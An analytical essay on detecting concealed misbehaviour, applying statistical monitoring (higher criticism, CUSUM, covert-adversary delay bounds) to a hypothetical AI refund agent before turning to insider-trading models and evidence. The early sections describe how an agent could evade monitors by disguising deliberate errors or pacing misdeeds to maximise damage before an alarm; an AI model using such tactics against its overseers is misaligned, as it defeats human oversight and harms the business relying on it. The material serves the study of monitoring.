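An agent that can work more carefully than usual could create a similar mixture. If the refund agent made 36 honest mistakes a day instead of 50 and added 14 deliberate ones, the daily count would still average 50. More detailed records can reveal this. ZivariFard and colleagues note that no such mixture exists in the standard radio model, where the warden sees the full reading plus bell-curve noise. Mixing weaker and stronger signals leaves the average unchanged but spreads the readings more widely. The shop could likewise compare which kinds of requests its agent gets wrong, as well as how many.

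### A few bad cases among many

Adding up all the scores is the best test when misbehavior is spread evenly, but it can miss a few misbehaving agents among many. Donoho and Jin describe the second situation with two numbers, β and r. Among n cases, a fraction n^(−β) involve misbehavior, with β between ½ and 1, so a larger β means rarer misbehavior. Misbehavior raises a case's score by √(2r log n) standard deviations, so r measures how large the misdeeds are. At r = 1, this increase is about as large as the highest score that honest cases produce by chance.

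Whether any test can succeed depends on a boundary that follows from work by the statistician Ingster:

- ρ(β) = β − ½ when β is between ½ and ¾
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between ¾ and 1

For large n, the error rates of the best test add up to almost zero if r is above ρ(β). If r is below it, they add up to almost one, which is no better than flagging at random. The table applies the formula to 10,000 agents and compares the results with those for a monitor that checks only the highest score.

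| Misbehaving agents among 10,000 | Boundary for the best test (standard deviations) | Boundary for the highest score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When ten or fewer agents misbehave, checking only the highest score works as well as any other method. When more do, the monitor can do better by also using moderately high scores. The ten agents in the first section each issued 14 extra refunds, which raised their scores by 2.0 standard deviations, just below the boundary. The formula is exact only in the limit of very many agents. For 10,000 agents, it shows roughly where detection starts to be possible, and reliable detection takes somewhat larger shifts.

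The likelihood ratio test reaches this boundary, but the monitor needs to know β and r in advance to calculate it. Higher criticism avoids this problem. Donoho and Jin took the idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, and Donoho and Jin make this comparison at every significance level, not just at 5%:

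HC = max over α of √n × (F(α) − α)/√(α(1 − α)).

Here F(α) is the share of cases that score at or above the threshold an honest case would reach with probability α. The statistic is the largest excess of F(α) over α, measured in standard deviations, across the levels of α.

Suppose 60 of 10,000 agents each issue about 18 extra refunds, which raises their scores by 2.5 standard deviations. The total over all agents is then only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. If every agent were honest, about 13.5 would score above 3 by chance, give or take 3.7. With the 60 misbehaving agents, about 32 score that high, which is five standard deviations more than expected. This is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the list of 32 agents includes about 13 honest ones and leaves out more than 40 of the 60 misbehaving ones.

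Donoho and Jin found that for small shifts, the most informative cut-off is twice the shift. If misbehavior raises scores by 1.5 standard deviations, misbehaving agents are most common around 1.5, but the monitor should count scores above 3. Few misbehaving agents score that high, but the number of honest agents falls even faster as the cut-off rises. Since the monitor does not know the shift, it has to try many cut-offs. This reduces its sensitivity only slightly, because the value of HC that noise alone tends to produce grows extremely slowly, roughly as √(2 log log n).

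Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism detects misbehavior everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require knowing how rare or how large the misdeeds are. Cai and Wu extended this result to misdeeds of varying size and to many kinds of noise that don't follow a bell curve. If the misdeeds vary in size in Donoho and Jin's original setting, the largest ones set the boundary.

Higher criticism depends on an accurate baseline even more than a simple total does, because it relies on rare scores. If the standard deviation of honest agents' scores were 7% larger than assumed, about 25 honest agents would score above 3 instead of 13.5. The count would be three standard deviations too high even with no misbehavior.

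### Detection over time

So far, the monitor has waited for a complete record before testing it. In practice, an agent may behave well for months and then change, perhaps after a software update, and the monitor should detect the change soon afterward. Testing only the latest day ignores earlier evidence, but adding up the whole history dilutes the bad days with months of good behavior.

The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", solves this problem by keeping a running total of evidence that never drops below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe it in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. After observation number t, the total is

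W(t) = max(W(t−1) + ℓ(t), 0),

where ℓ(t) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the latest observation. On average, ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it, so W stays near zero and then starts to climb. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change was invisible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

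For a change of fixed size and a long average time γ between false alarms, the expected delay is roughly

log γ / D(P₁‖P₀).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. The monitor needs about log γ nats of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation provides D nats on average. The paper applies the formula to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. Its signals provide about 3.5 nats per token (one of the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

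Suppose the refund agent starts waiving the rule for seven extra customers a day, which is one standard deviation. Each day then provides half a nat of evidence. If the shop accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days, it needs log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the formula gives a delay of about 14 days. Because the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ, the shop could reduce false alarms to one every 10,000 days and take only about five days longer to detect the change.

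The shop may not know how many extra refunds to expect, and it needs that number to calculate ℓ. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a version of CUSUM from 1971 that estimates the size of the change from the data. In the long run, its delay is the same as if the monitor had known the size. Small changes still take longer to detect. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) derives a limit on the delay for all changes above a minimum size. The limit grows with the inverse square of that minimum, and no single limit covers every possible change.

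An agent that knows the monitor's false alarm rate can take advantage of this. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) analyze such an agent in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. The simple formula for the delay no longer applies because it assumes the size of the change stays fixed as false alarms become rarer. The table uses their exact formulas for the refund shop, again with one false alarm every 1,000 days, and assumes the shop knows what size of change to look for.

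| Extra refunds per day | Average days until an alarm | Improper refunds by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 73 |
| 2 | 70 | 139 |
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 330 | 165 |
| 0.2 | 592 | 118 |

The agent does the most damage at somewhat less than one extra refund a day. At higher rates the alarm comes too soon, and at lower rates the extra time does not make up for the fewer refunds per day. At the lowest rate in the table, the alarm takes more than half as long as a false alarm would, so it is very little evidence about whether the agent is misbehaving.

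In this model, the most damage an agent can do before an alarm is proportional to √γ. If the shop sets its threshold to make false alarms four times rarer, an agent that adapts can do up to twice as much damage before an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to separate observations, such as daily counts. In its model, an agent can again make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ rather than log γ by shrinking its misbehavior as false alarms become rarer.

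## How does the fear of being caught change the best hiding strategy?

Kyle's insider hides his trades only to protect the price he gets. If his orders did not move the price, he would buy as many shares as he could, because nobody in the model can fine or jail him. An insider who fears prosecution has more reason to hold back, because a larger trade makes prosecution more likely and usually raises the penalty.

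In *Insider trading with penalties*, Carré, Collin-Dufresne and Gabriel (2022) extend Kyle's single-auction model with a penalty that rises with trade size. Most models of this kind treat the noise traders as one large trader. Ma and colleagues split them into N separate traders, so they can calculate how much more an insider should trade as N increases.

### Legal risk in a crowd

In their model, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, and only the insider knows which. Each of the N noise traders places an independent order that averages zero. Purchases and sales partly cancel, so the crowd's net order grows only with √N. The insider orders z shares in a single auction, and a regulator then prosecutes him successfully with probability

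1 − exp(−λ(N^(−β) z)).

The letters λ and β have new meanings here. The function λ converts the size of a trade into legal risk. It is zero if the insider does not trade, and it rises with the size of his purchase or sale. The exponent β measures how much cover the crowd provides, with 0 meaning none. If β is ½, a crowd 100 times larger lets him trade ten times as much at the same risk. β is ½, for example, if the regulator opens an investigation whenever the market's total order flow is unusually large.

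Penalties can be civil or criminal. A civil penalty is a multiple χ of the insider's profit. At χ = 1, he only gives the profit back. US law allows a civil penalty of up to three times the profit. A criminal penalty depends on the trade itself, whether or not it made money. It represents both prison and fines.

### The stealth index

The insider's best order grows in proportion to N^γ, where N is the size of the crowd. Ma and colleagues call the exponent γ the stealth index. A lower index means more stealth, because the insider's order grows more slowly as the crowd grows.

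Suppose there are 10,000 noise traders, and each one's order has a standard deviation of 10 shares. Their net order then has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, as in the earlier example of the $50 share. The table leaves out a multiplier that does not depend on N.

| Stealth index γ | Insider's order among 10,000 traders | Among 1,000,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 shares | 10 shares |
| ¼ | 100 shares | 316 shares |
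| ½ | 1,000 shares | 10,000 shares |

At γ = 0, the insider trades on the scale of one person. In a crowd of 10,000 people, he trades about ten times that much at γ = ¼ and matches the crowd's net flow at γ = ½. Even the amount at γ = ½ is a small part of the shares that change hands. If the orders follow a bell curve, the 10,000 traders order about 80,000 shares in total, counting both purchases and sales.

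When γ is below ½, the insider's price impact disappears as the crowd grows. His order is proportional to N^γ and the noise to N^(½), so the ratio of his order to the noise shrinks toward zero. The market maker then learns almost nothing from the order flow and leaves the price at its starting value.

In the example with 10,000 traders and γ = ¼, the insider's order is already only a tenth of the noise. If Kyle's insider bought 100 shares instead of 1,000 when the $50 share was worth $60, and the market maker expected this caution, the price would rise by about 10 cents instead of $5. Someone who watched only the total order flow could hardly detect him, because the total variation distance between the order flow with and without his trade would be about 4%.

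At γ = ½, the ratio of the insider's order to the crowd's stays constant and the price keeps responding, as in Kyle's model. If γ were above ½, the insider's order would be far larger than the crowd's, the price would jump to the true value, and he would earn nothing. So γ cannot exceed ½, however weak the regulator is.

### What determines the index

Suppose first that the insider faces only civil penalties and his price impact is negligible. He gains a fixed amount g on each share, so his expected profit after penalties is

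g z × [1 − χ(1 − exp(−λ(N^(−β) z)))].

If we write his order as z = N^β u, the expression becomes N^β times a quantity that depends on u but not on N. The best u is therefore the same for every N, and his order grows in proportion to N^β. The stealth index is β or ½, whichever is smaller.

The penalty multiple χ changes u but not the index. The next table gives the solution when legal risk grows with the square of the trade (λ(u) = u²).

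| Civil penalty as a multiple of profit | Insider's order, relative to the first row | Chance of prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |

Raising the penalty from one to three times the profit halves the insider's order. At each penalty level, he accepts the same chance of prosecution in a crowd of a million as in a crowd of ten thousand, but he trades more in the larger crowd because it hides him better. The gain per share, g, multiplies both his profit and his penalty, so it does not affect his order. He buys as many shares when the gain is $1 a share as when it is $10, whereas Kyle's insider would buy ten times as many at $10.

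Criminal penalties can push the index below β. Suppose the penalty grows like z^α for large trades, and legal risk grows like u^θ when it is small. The expected penalty is then roughly

(N^(−β) z)^θ × z^α,

while the profit grows only in proportion to z. The best order is about the size at which the two are comparable, which gives

γ = βθ / (θ + α − 1),

again with a maximum of ½. If α = 1, the penalty grows no faster than the profit and the index is β, as before. With β = ¼ and both θ and α equal to 2, the index falls from ¼ to ⅙. Among 10,000 noise traders, the insider then orders about five times as much as one of them instead of ten times. The chance of prosecution no longer stays fixed. It falls as the crowd grows, because he uses only part of the additional cover.

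A criminal penalty also makes the insider care how much he gains per share, because the penalty does not grow with that gain. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the share starts at one-third of a dollar. When the news is good, he can gain twice as much per share as when it is bad, and he trades about 70% more.

Civil penalties tied to profit would also, on their own, barely punish the most reckless trades. A huge order moves the price to the true value, which eliminates both the insider's profit and the penalty.

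Ma and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every crowd size under civil penalties, and that the limit for large crowds is unique when γ is below ½. The proof requires legal risk to rise at least in proportion to the size of the trade. In their example where legal risk levels off for large trades and the criminal penalty is capped, arbitrarily large trades can be optimal.

### Estimates from prosecuted cases

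The formula gives what the index should be if the regulator's rule is known, but nobody observes β directly. Ma and colleagues therefore worked backward from the trades of insiders the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued. They assumed civil penalties only, legal risk that grows with the square of the trade's size, and noise traders whose orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. They then chose N and γ so that the model reproduced the insiders' volume and its relation to total volume.

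The first data set comes from a 1992 study by the economist Lisa Meulbroek, and the second from the cases used in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2018).

| | First calibration | Second calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 320 defendants, 1980–1989 | 530 cases, 1995–2018 |
| Insider's volume | 9,819 shares a day (average) | 4,900 shares (median) |
| Insider's share of total volume (median) | 11.3% | 2.6% |
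| Estimated number of noise traders | 46,000 to 62,000 | 109,000 |
| Estimated stealth index | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.20 |

In the first calibration, the insider trades about ten times as much as one noise trader, but only 4% to 5% as much as the noise traders' combined net flow. In the second, he trades about five times as much as one noise trader and 1.5% as much as the net flow. Both comparisons use the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. Ma and colleagues suggest that insiders became more careful after 2000 as enforcement grew.

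The estimates consistently place insiders between one trader and the whole crowd, but the values depend heavily on the assumptions. The data can't determine both the number of noise traders and the size of their orders, so the calibration fixes the standard deviation of those orders at 1,000 shares. At 100 shares, the same equations would give about six million noise traders for the first data set. With a civil penalty of three times the profit, the index would rise from 0.27 to about 0.34.

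The fit also implies that the average noise trader orders fewer than two shares, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a few very large orders among many tiny ones, but the low average makes the estimated crowd size hard to take literally. The second calibration reuses the order sizes from the first, so some of the apparent increase in caution could reflect changes in how everyone else traded.

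The calibrations also do not test whether legal risk explains the insiders' restraint. They set γ equal to β and estimate both from trade size, so an insider who traded little because he had little money would produce the same estimate. The estimates are evidence against one version of the model, in which unusual total order flow triggers investigations and penalties are only civil. In that version, β and γ would both be ½, well above either range.

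As a check, Ma and colleagues compare the model's chance of prosecution with an independent estimate by Patel and Putniņš, who put the average detection rate at about 15%. The model gives 11.6% if the penalty is three times the profit, and 39% if the penalty equals the profit. As in the earlier table, these figures depend only on the assumed penalty and the assumed shape of legal risk, not on the trading data.

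### When the investigation runs during trading

An insider who trades over several weeks has to decide when to take risks and how large to make them. In Qiao and Xia's model, he trades continuously until the asset's value is announced. The faster he trades, the more likely the regulator is to catch him at that moment. If he is successfully prosecuted, he has to stop trading, loses his profit and pays a penalty that can depend on everything he has done so far. If he isn't caught before the announcement, he keeps his profit and is no longer at risk.

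The crowd is again large enough to make price impact negligible, so the insider does not need to react to the price and can fix his whole schedule in advance. The formula for the stealth index is the same as in Ma and colleagues' model, but the schedule is new. Qiao and Xia solve for it in several special cases but do not prove that a solution exists in general.

In the first case, the risk at each moment is proportional to the insider's trading rate, and the criminal penalty grows faster than the rate. He trades faster and faster as the announcement approaches because an early burst of trading stays on his record and raises the penalty if any later trade leads to his prosecution. Almost no trades follow a burst just before the announcement, so it adds very little to the penalty he expects.

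Suppose the penalty adds up the square of his trading rate over time. His rate is then proportional to

(1 − t/T)^(−⅓),

where T is the length of the trading period. Halfway through, he trades 26% faster than at the start. With 1% of the time left, he trades 4.6 times as fast. Kyle's insider speeds up far more, to 100 times his initial rate for the same mispricing. Legal risk slows the final rush but does not prevent it.

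This result depends on the regulator ending its investigation at the announcement. A real regulator can review trades after the news is out, when it knows which ones were profitable.

In the second case, the regulator becomes worse at noticing small trades. The parameter η describes how quickly the risk of detection falls as the insider slows down. Halving his trading rate divides that risk by 2^η, which is 4 when η = 2 and about 4,000 when η = 12. Qiao and Xia suppose that the regulator tries to compensate by basing the penalty more on the insider's most aggressive trading. The insider's best strategy is then to trade at a constant rate.

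If the penalty grows with the square of the trading rate, tripling the penalty reduces the rate by 31% at η = 2 but by only 8% at η = 12. At η = 12, the risk of being caught is so sensitive to the rate that trading slightly slower offsets the larger penalty. Weaker investigation, meaning a higher η, also raises the stealth index, because γ = βη/(η + α − 1) moves closer to β. With β = ¼ and 10,000 noise traders, the scale of the insider's trading rises from 4.6 to 8.4 times one trader's orders as η goes from 2 to 12. Higher penalties still reduce insider trading in this model, but they are a poor substitute for noticing small trades.

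In the third case, the penalty is only a multiple of profit, and the risk is again proportional to the trading rate. Buying 1,000 shares in one morning then has the same total risk, profit and expected penalty as buying them evenly over a month. The model determines how much the insider trades in total but not when, because infinitely many schedules are equally good for him. Even an investigator who knew everything about his incentives could not predict whether he would trade in a burst or steadily. A criminal penalty that weighs bursts more heavily leaves only one best schedule, with trading again rising toward the announcement.

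### When the investigation comes afterward

The final rush disappears if the regulator investigates only after trading has ended, perhaps because of a whistleblower. *Insider trading with penalties, entropy and quadratic BSDEs* (Çetin 2023, an early version of a 2025 journal article) adds such an investigation to Kyle's continuous market. The investigation succeeds with a fixed probability, however much the insider has traded. If it does, he loses his gains and pays a fine proportional to the square of his trading rate, added up over the day. A late trade carries the same penalty as an early one, so he can't escape legal risk by waiting.

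In this model, the crowd does not grow, and the insider's trades still move the price. The strength of the penalty, κ, rises with both the fine and the chance of a successful investigation. At κ = 1, the penalty raises the cost of trading faster by as much as a price impact of $0.01 would. The table applies Çetin's formulas to the $50 share, with noise of 1,000 shares over the day.

| Penalty strength κ | Shares per day per dollar of mispricing, at the opening | At the close | Private information in the final price |
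|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kyle) | 100 | no limit | 100% |
| 1 | 62 | 100 | 38% |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | 4% |

An insider who fears punishment does not push the price all the way to the true value, because the last few dollars of mispricing are not worth the additional fine. As in Kyle's model, total order flow has exactly the same distribution as noise, so fear of punishment does not make him any more visible to someone who watches only orders.

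It makes the insider harder to find once the value is known. If the share turns out to be worth $60, his net purchases at κ = 1 average 618 shares with a standard deviation of 786, instead of exactly 1,000 shares as in Kyle's market. Noise trading alone averages zero shares with a standard deviation of 1,000. A single day's trading is no longer strong evidence. At κ = 5, an observer who compared order flow with later changes in value would need about 150 days of such trading to have an even chance of detecting it, at a false positive rate of 1%. A regulator who can inspect the insider's own account does not face this problem.

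As the penalty becomes more severe, the expected fine first rises and then falls toward zero, because the insider eventually trades so little that there is little to punish. A regulator who collects little in fines may therefore be imposing very weak penalties or deterring nearly all insider trading.

### What the insider has to know

All these results assume that the insider knows the detection rule. In Ma and colleagues' model, the insider knows how legal risk rises with the size of his trade, how much cover the crowd provides and what penalty he would face. In Qiao and Xia's model, he also knows how the risk depends on his trading pace and when the risk ends. The regulator follows a fixed rule, although a real regulator could anticipate the insider's response when choosing penalties and triggers.

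None of the calibrations measures how likely actual insiders think they are to be caught. A trader has few opportunities to learn the odds by experiment, since one prosecution may end his career, and if he isn't prosecuted, he learns little about how close he came.

Misjudging λ can substantially reduce an insider's expected profit. In the earlier example, where the civil penalty is three times the profit, the best order carries a 12% chance of prosecution. An insider who thinks λ is half its true value orders 41% too much, which raises his chance of prosecution to 22% and cuts his expected profit by a quarter. If he thinks λ is twice its true value, he orders 29% too little and loses about 11% of his expected profit.

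Uncertainty alone has much less effect. Suppose the same insider thinks λ is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its true value. His best order is about 1% larger than if he knew the rule exactly, because he cares only about his average profit. In this example, keeping the rule secret wouldn't change his behavior much unless it led him to misjudge the average risk.

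## Do real insiders trade this way, and do market measures notice?

In the models, an insider paces his trades, hides them among other people's, and trades less when prosecution becomes more likely. Economists can check these predictions because some informed traders' records become public. When the SEC takes insiders to court, it describes their trades, and US law requires activist shareholders to report their recent purchases.

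### How prosecuted insiders trade

*Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019) collects more than 5,000 trades in 840 companies from SEC cases between 1995 and 2015. About 80% of the insiders traded on more than one date. Among them, the median insider spread trades fairly evenly over 71% of the time that the information was valuable. Insiders split their trades 18% less when they expected a merger, which can become public at any moment. Age, gender and profession made little difference.

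Real insiders split their trades into far fewer pieces than the insider in Kyle's model. In a later and larger sample, the median insider made two trades over two weeks. The share who split at all varies between versions of this research. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) cites an earlier version in which almost 70% of insiders did not split their trades as Kyle's model predicts.

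Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta note that the economist Peter Koudijs found support for Kyle's model in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, before modern insider trading laws. He relied on correlations in stock returns, while the American studies use records of individual trades.

Most illegal positions are modest. *How much does an illegal insider trade?* (Frino, Satchell and Wong, 2009) examined 247 positions that insiders built between 1996 and 2004 ahead of mergers and earnings reports. The median was 4,430 shares, less than half the average for the 1980s cases in *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (Meulbroek, 1992).

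When the price change was 1% larger, the insiders in Frino and colleagues' sample traded 0.49% more shares. The insider in Kyle's model would trade 1% more, and an insider who faced only civil penalties in Ma and colleagues' model would trade the same number. Real insiders therefore fall between the two models' predictions.

When the penalty per share was 1% higher, insiders traded 0.79% fewer shares. Part of this relationship may be arithmetic, because dividing the same penalty by more shares gives a smaller penalty per share.

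Frino and colleagues also found that insiders traded less as the announcement approached, whereas Kyle's insider and the one in Qiao and Xia's main case trade faster. Real insiders may expect a regulator to look hardest at trades just before the news. Another possible explanation is that someone who starts late has less time to build a position.

Even a modest position can be a large part of a day's trading. In the 1995–2015 cases, insiders accounted for nearly 10% of stock volume and 30% of option volume on the days they traded. The stock average is far above the 2.6% median in Ma and colleagues' second calibration, probably because a few insiders who trade very heavily raise the average.

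### Do insiders respond to legal risk?

The most direct evidence comes from the 2024 journal version of Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, which used 530 SEC investigations covering more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018. The tips were valuable, with stock prices moving by an average of 49% between the tip and the announcement for mergers and 18% for earnings reports. The median insider made about $95,000, and the median financial penalty was $160,000.

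In their model, higher legal risk makes the insider trade less and earlier. Without that risk, he would concentrate his trades near the announcement. A regulator who looks for abnormal volume gives him a reason to spread his trades more evenly over time, which moves some of them to earlier dates.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested this with two events that changed legal risk for some insiders more than for others. The first was *United States v. Newman and Chiasson*, a 2014 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York that narrowed insider trading law. It mainly reduced the risk for people who traded on second-hand tips, so they compared those traders with insiders who got their information directly. The second was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan known for pursuing insider trading aggressively. For this event, they compared insiders in his district with insiders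 elsewhere.

Insiders responded to both events as the model predicts. After Newman, those with second-hand tips increased their dollar volume by 31% of a standard deviation. During Bharara's tenure, insiders in his district cut their share of trading by 67% on the study's normalized measure. The tips they acted on were also more valuable, by 20% of a standard deviation, which suggests that they did not trade on weaker ones.

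The evidence on timing is weaker. Insiders traded later when the risk fell and earlier when it rose, but only the Newman result was statistically significant.

All of these insiders were caught, and by one estimate the authorities detect only about 15% of cases. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their results a lower bound. If the SEC finds cases by looking for unusual volume, it will mostly catch people who ignore legal risk and miss the more careful ones. To check, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta looked separately at cases referred by exchanges, brokers and industry regulators, which probably began with a suspicious trading pattern. Even these insiders responded to both events.

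An earlier test supports the same conclusion. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) found that insiders exposed by whistleblowers cut their trades more sharply than other insiders did after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened enforcement. The SEC's usual methods had missed these traders, who were probably more sophisticated.

The lower-bound argument holds only if the SEC's choice of cases stayed the same. If Newman made small tipping cases hard to win, the SEC may have brought only larger ones, and the average trade in its cases would have grown even if nobody traded differently. *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law* avoids this problem by studying hedge funds' trading in general. While Newman was in force, affected funds' trades predicted earnings surprises better than before. The same funds did not get better at picking stocks where the old legal risk remained.

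Perceived risk also seems to matter. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that insiders traded more cautiously when more people searched Google for "illegal insider trading". Insiders could hardly respond to a risk they had not noticed, though search volume doesn't measure what any particular insider believed.

This caution keeps much of the private information out of the price. By the end of the insiders' trading, the price had moved on average no more than 40% of the way to its value after the announcement. In Kyle's continuous market, it would have moved the whole way. Prices also contained less private information when legal risk was high, as in Çetin's model.

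### Which trades move prices?

Before researchers had many records of individual insiders, they looked for signs of informed trading in the sizes of ordinary trades. Barclay and Warner (1993), in *Stealth Trading and Volatility*, divided trades on the New York Stock Exchange into small, medium and large. Most trades were small, but most of the cumulative change in prices occurred on medium-sized trades. This led to the stealth trading hypothesis, which holds that informed traders prefer medium-sized orders because large orders attract attention, while many small ones take time and cost more in fees.

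*Stealth-trading* (Chakravarty, 2001) confirmed the pattern with exchange records that showed who placed each order. Medium-sized trades by institutions, such as investment funds, accounted for the disproportionate price changes.

Neither study observed what the traders knew, so both inferred it from price movements. Illegal insiders' positions provide only loose support. About 64% of the positions in Frino and colleagues' sample were below 9,900 shares, the upper limit for a medium-sized trade, but that figure includes small positions, and each position is the sum of an insider's trades. The size categories are also less informative now because computer programs routinely split large orders into small ones.

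Meulbroek had records of actual insiders' trades and concluded that the market detects them. On days when insiders traded, the stock's return was 3 percentage points higher than expected. Almost half of the price rise before takeovers happened on those days.

However, any heavy buying can raise a price. Chakravarty and McConnell (1999), in *Does Insider Trading Really Move Stock Prices?*, argued that an insider's purchases should be compared with other people's purchases. They made this comparison for Ivan Boesky's purchases of Carnation, a food company. Boesky, a speculator, bought 1.7 million shares in the summer of 1984 after an illegal tip that Nestlé would take the company over. Carnation's price rose 26% that summer, while the broader market rose 8.5%.

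Boesky's purchases raised the price, but so did other traders' purchases, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable. When Chakravarty and McConnell used Meulbroek's method on the same data, they found that Boesky had moved the price. This is only one case, and the test could have missed a small difference. Still, the lack of a detectable difference is what Kyle's model predicts, because the market maker responds to total order flow without knowing who placed the orders.

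Boesky also had plenty of other trading to hide among. On days when he bought, trades started by sellers ran at about 25,700 shares an hour, compared with 13,200 on other days that summer. He may have chosen busy days, or his own buying may have drawn in more trading, because some investors tried to follow him.

### Why price impact can fall when informed traders are active

Activist shareholders' trades are legal, and they offer a larger sample that doesn't depend on a regulator having noticed anything suspicious. In the 2000s, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a US company and wanted to influence its management had ten days to file a Schedule 13D, which lists every trade from the previous 60 days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, collected 1,725 such filings from 2001 to 2010.

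The activists had valuable information, since a stock typically rose by about 3% around the filing. They traded every two or three days and accounted for about a quarter of the volume on those days. The stock beat the market by 0.62% on days when they bought and fell slightly behind it on other days.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos then calculated the measures that researchers use to detect informed trading. They estimated Kyle's lambda by comparing price changes with order flow in five-minute periods. It averaged 12.35 on days when activists traded, about 27% lower than the 16.85 average on days when they did not. Spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, were also narrower. According to these measures, the market was safer for uninformed traders on the days when they were more likely to be selling to someone who knew more.

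One cause is that activists choose to trade on busy days, when heavy uninformed trading keeps price impact low. An observer who compares days will therefore see more informed trading when price impact is low, even though informed trading raises price impact on any given day.

Causation could also run the other way, with an activist's buying attracting other traders and making the day busy. To check this, Collin-Dufresne and Fos looked at the whole stock market, which one investor can hardly influence. Activists were more likely to buy when total market volume was high and when the market was falling.

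The investor Carl Icahn's trading in Chesapeake Energy in 2012 is one example of this pattern. His firm bought 49 million shares, about 7.5% of the company, on only 18 trading days. A common measure of how far the price moves per dollar traded was 38% lower on those days than on days the firm didn't buy.

The other cause is the kind of order that activists use. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A limit order names a price and waits for someone to accept it. Standard measures are based on the assumption that informed traders are in a hurry and use market orders. But Fos reports that activists used limit orders extensively, especially before they reached the 5% threshold, and that with these orders they earned the spread instead of paying it.

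Limit orders also distort the record of order flow. Researchers usually don't know who started a trade, so they count it as a purchase if it happens near the dealers' selling price and as a sale if it happens near their buying price. When an activist posts an offer to buy and someone accepts it, researchers count the trade as a sale. If the price then rises, the data show selling alongside a rising price, which lowers the estimated price impact.

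### When do standard measures detect insiders?

Activists can take weeks to build a stake, but many illegal insiders have less time. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern 2020) compares illegal trades on information that stayed valuable only briefly with illegal trades on information that lasted longer. For short-lived information, insider trading was reliably predicted by order imbalance (the size of the gap between purchases and sales) and the effective spread (based on how far trade prices lie from the midpoint of the dealers' quotes). For long-lived information, insiders avoided days when trading was expensive, and none of the standard measures was reliable.

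Traders who bought stolen press releases had even less time to trade. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into three newswire companies and stole earnings announcements a few hours before publication. Most companies used only one newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times. In a sample of about 44,000 announcements, Akey and colleagues could therefore compare those the hackers could read with similar ones they could not.

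When the hackers had access, the stock's movement that afternoon predicted the coming earnings surprise about three times as strongly. The overnight reaction to the published news was about 15% smaller, because the price had already moved part of the way. Trading volume, volatility and effective spreads were higher, but order imbalance, price impact and Kyle's lambda were not.

| Informed traders | Time to trade | Standard measures while they traded |
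|---|---|---|
| Activists (Collin-Dufresne and Fos) | Weeks | Price impact and spreads lower |
| Illegal insiders with long-lived information (Ahern) | Longer | No reliable sign |
| Illegal insiders with short-lived information (Ahern) | Short | Order imbalance and effective spread higher |
| Newswire hackers (Akey and colleagues) | Hours | Volume, volatility and effective spread higher; order imbalance and lambda unchanged |

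How freely traders can choose when to trade explains most of this table. A trader who must act this afternoon can't wait for busier trading to hide his orders, or for someone to accept a limit order. His trades then stand out from the day's usual activity, and dealers can respond by widening their spreads. A trader with weeks to spare can arrange his purchases so that the measures indicate less informed trading when he is buying.

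It does not explain why order imbalance revealed the insiders in Ahern's study but not the hackers. Part of the reason may be that Akey and colleagues could not get a full list of the illegal trades. They counted every report on a hacked newswire as exposed, including those the hackers ignored, which would dilute any effect. Some of the hackers also used derivatives.

*Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) compared days when prosecuted insiders traded with days about a month earlier, adjusting for changes at similar companies. Six of nine measures based on stock data changed significantly, but only one, the day's price range, changed in the direction that theory predicts. Spreads and order imbalance were lower when insiders traded.

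Timing doesn't appear to be the whole explanation, because the pattern persisted among insiders who received their tip within three trading days of the announcement. For these insiders, though, it came almost entirely from small stocks, where trading is harder and good timing is worth more. Narrow spreads in those stocks also suggest that some insiders used limit orders even when they had little time. Activists also had limited time once they passed 5% ownership, with at most ten days before filing. They bought more aggressively during that period, yet almost all the measures still showed easier trading than on other days.

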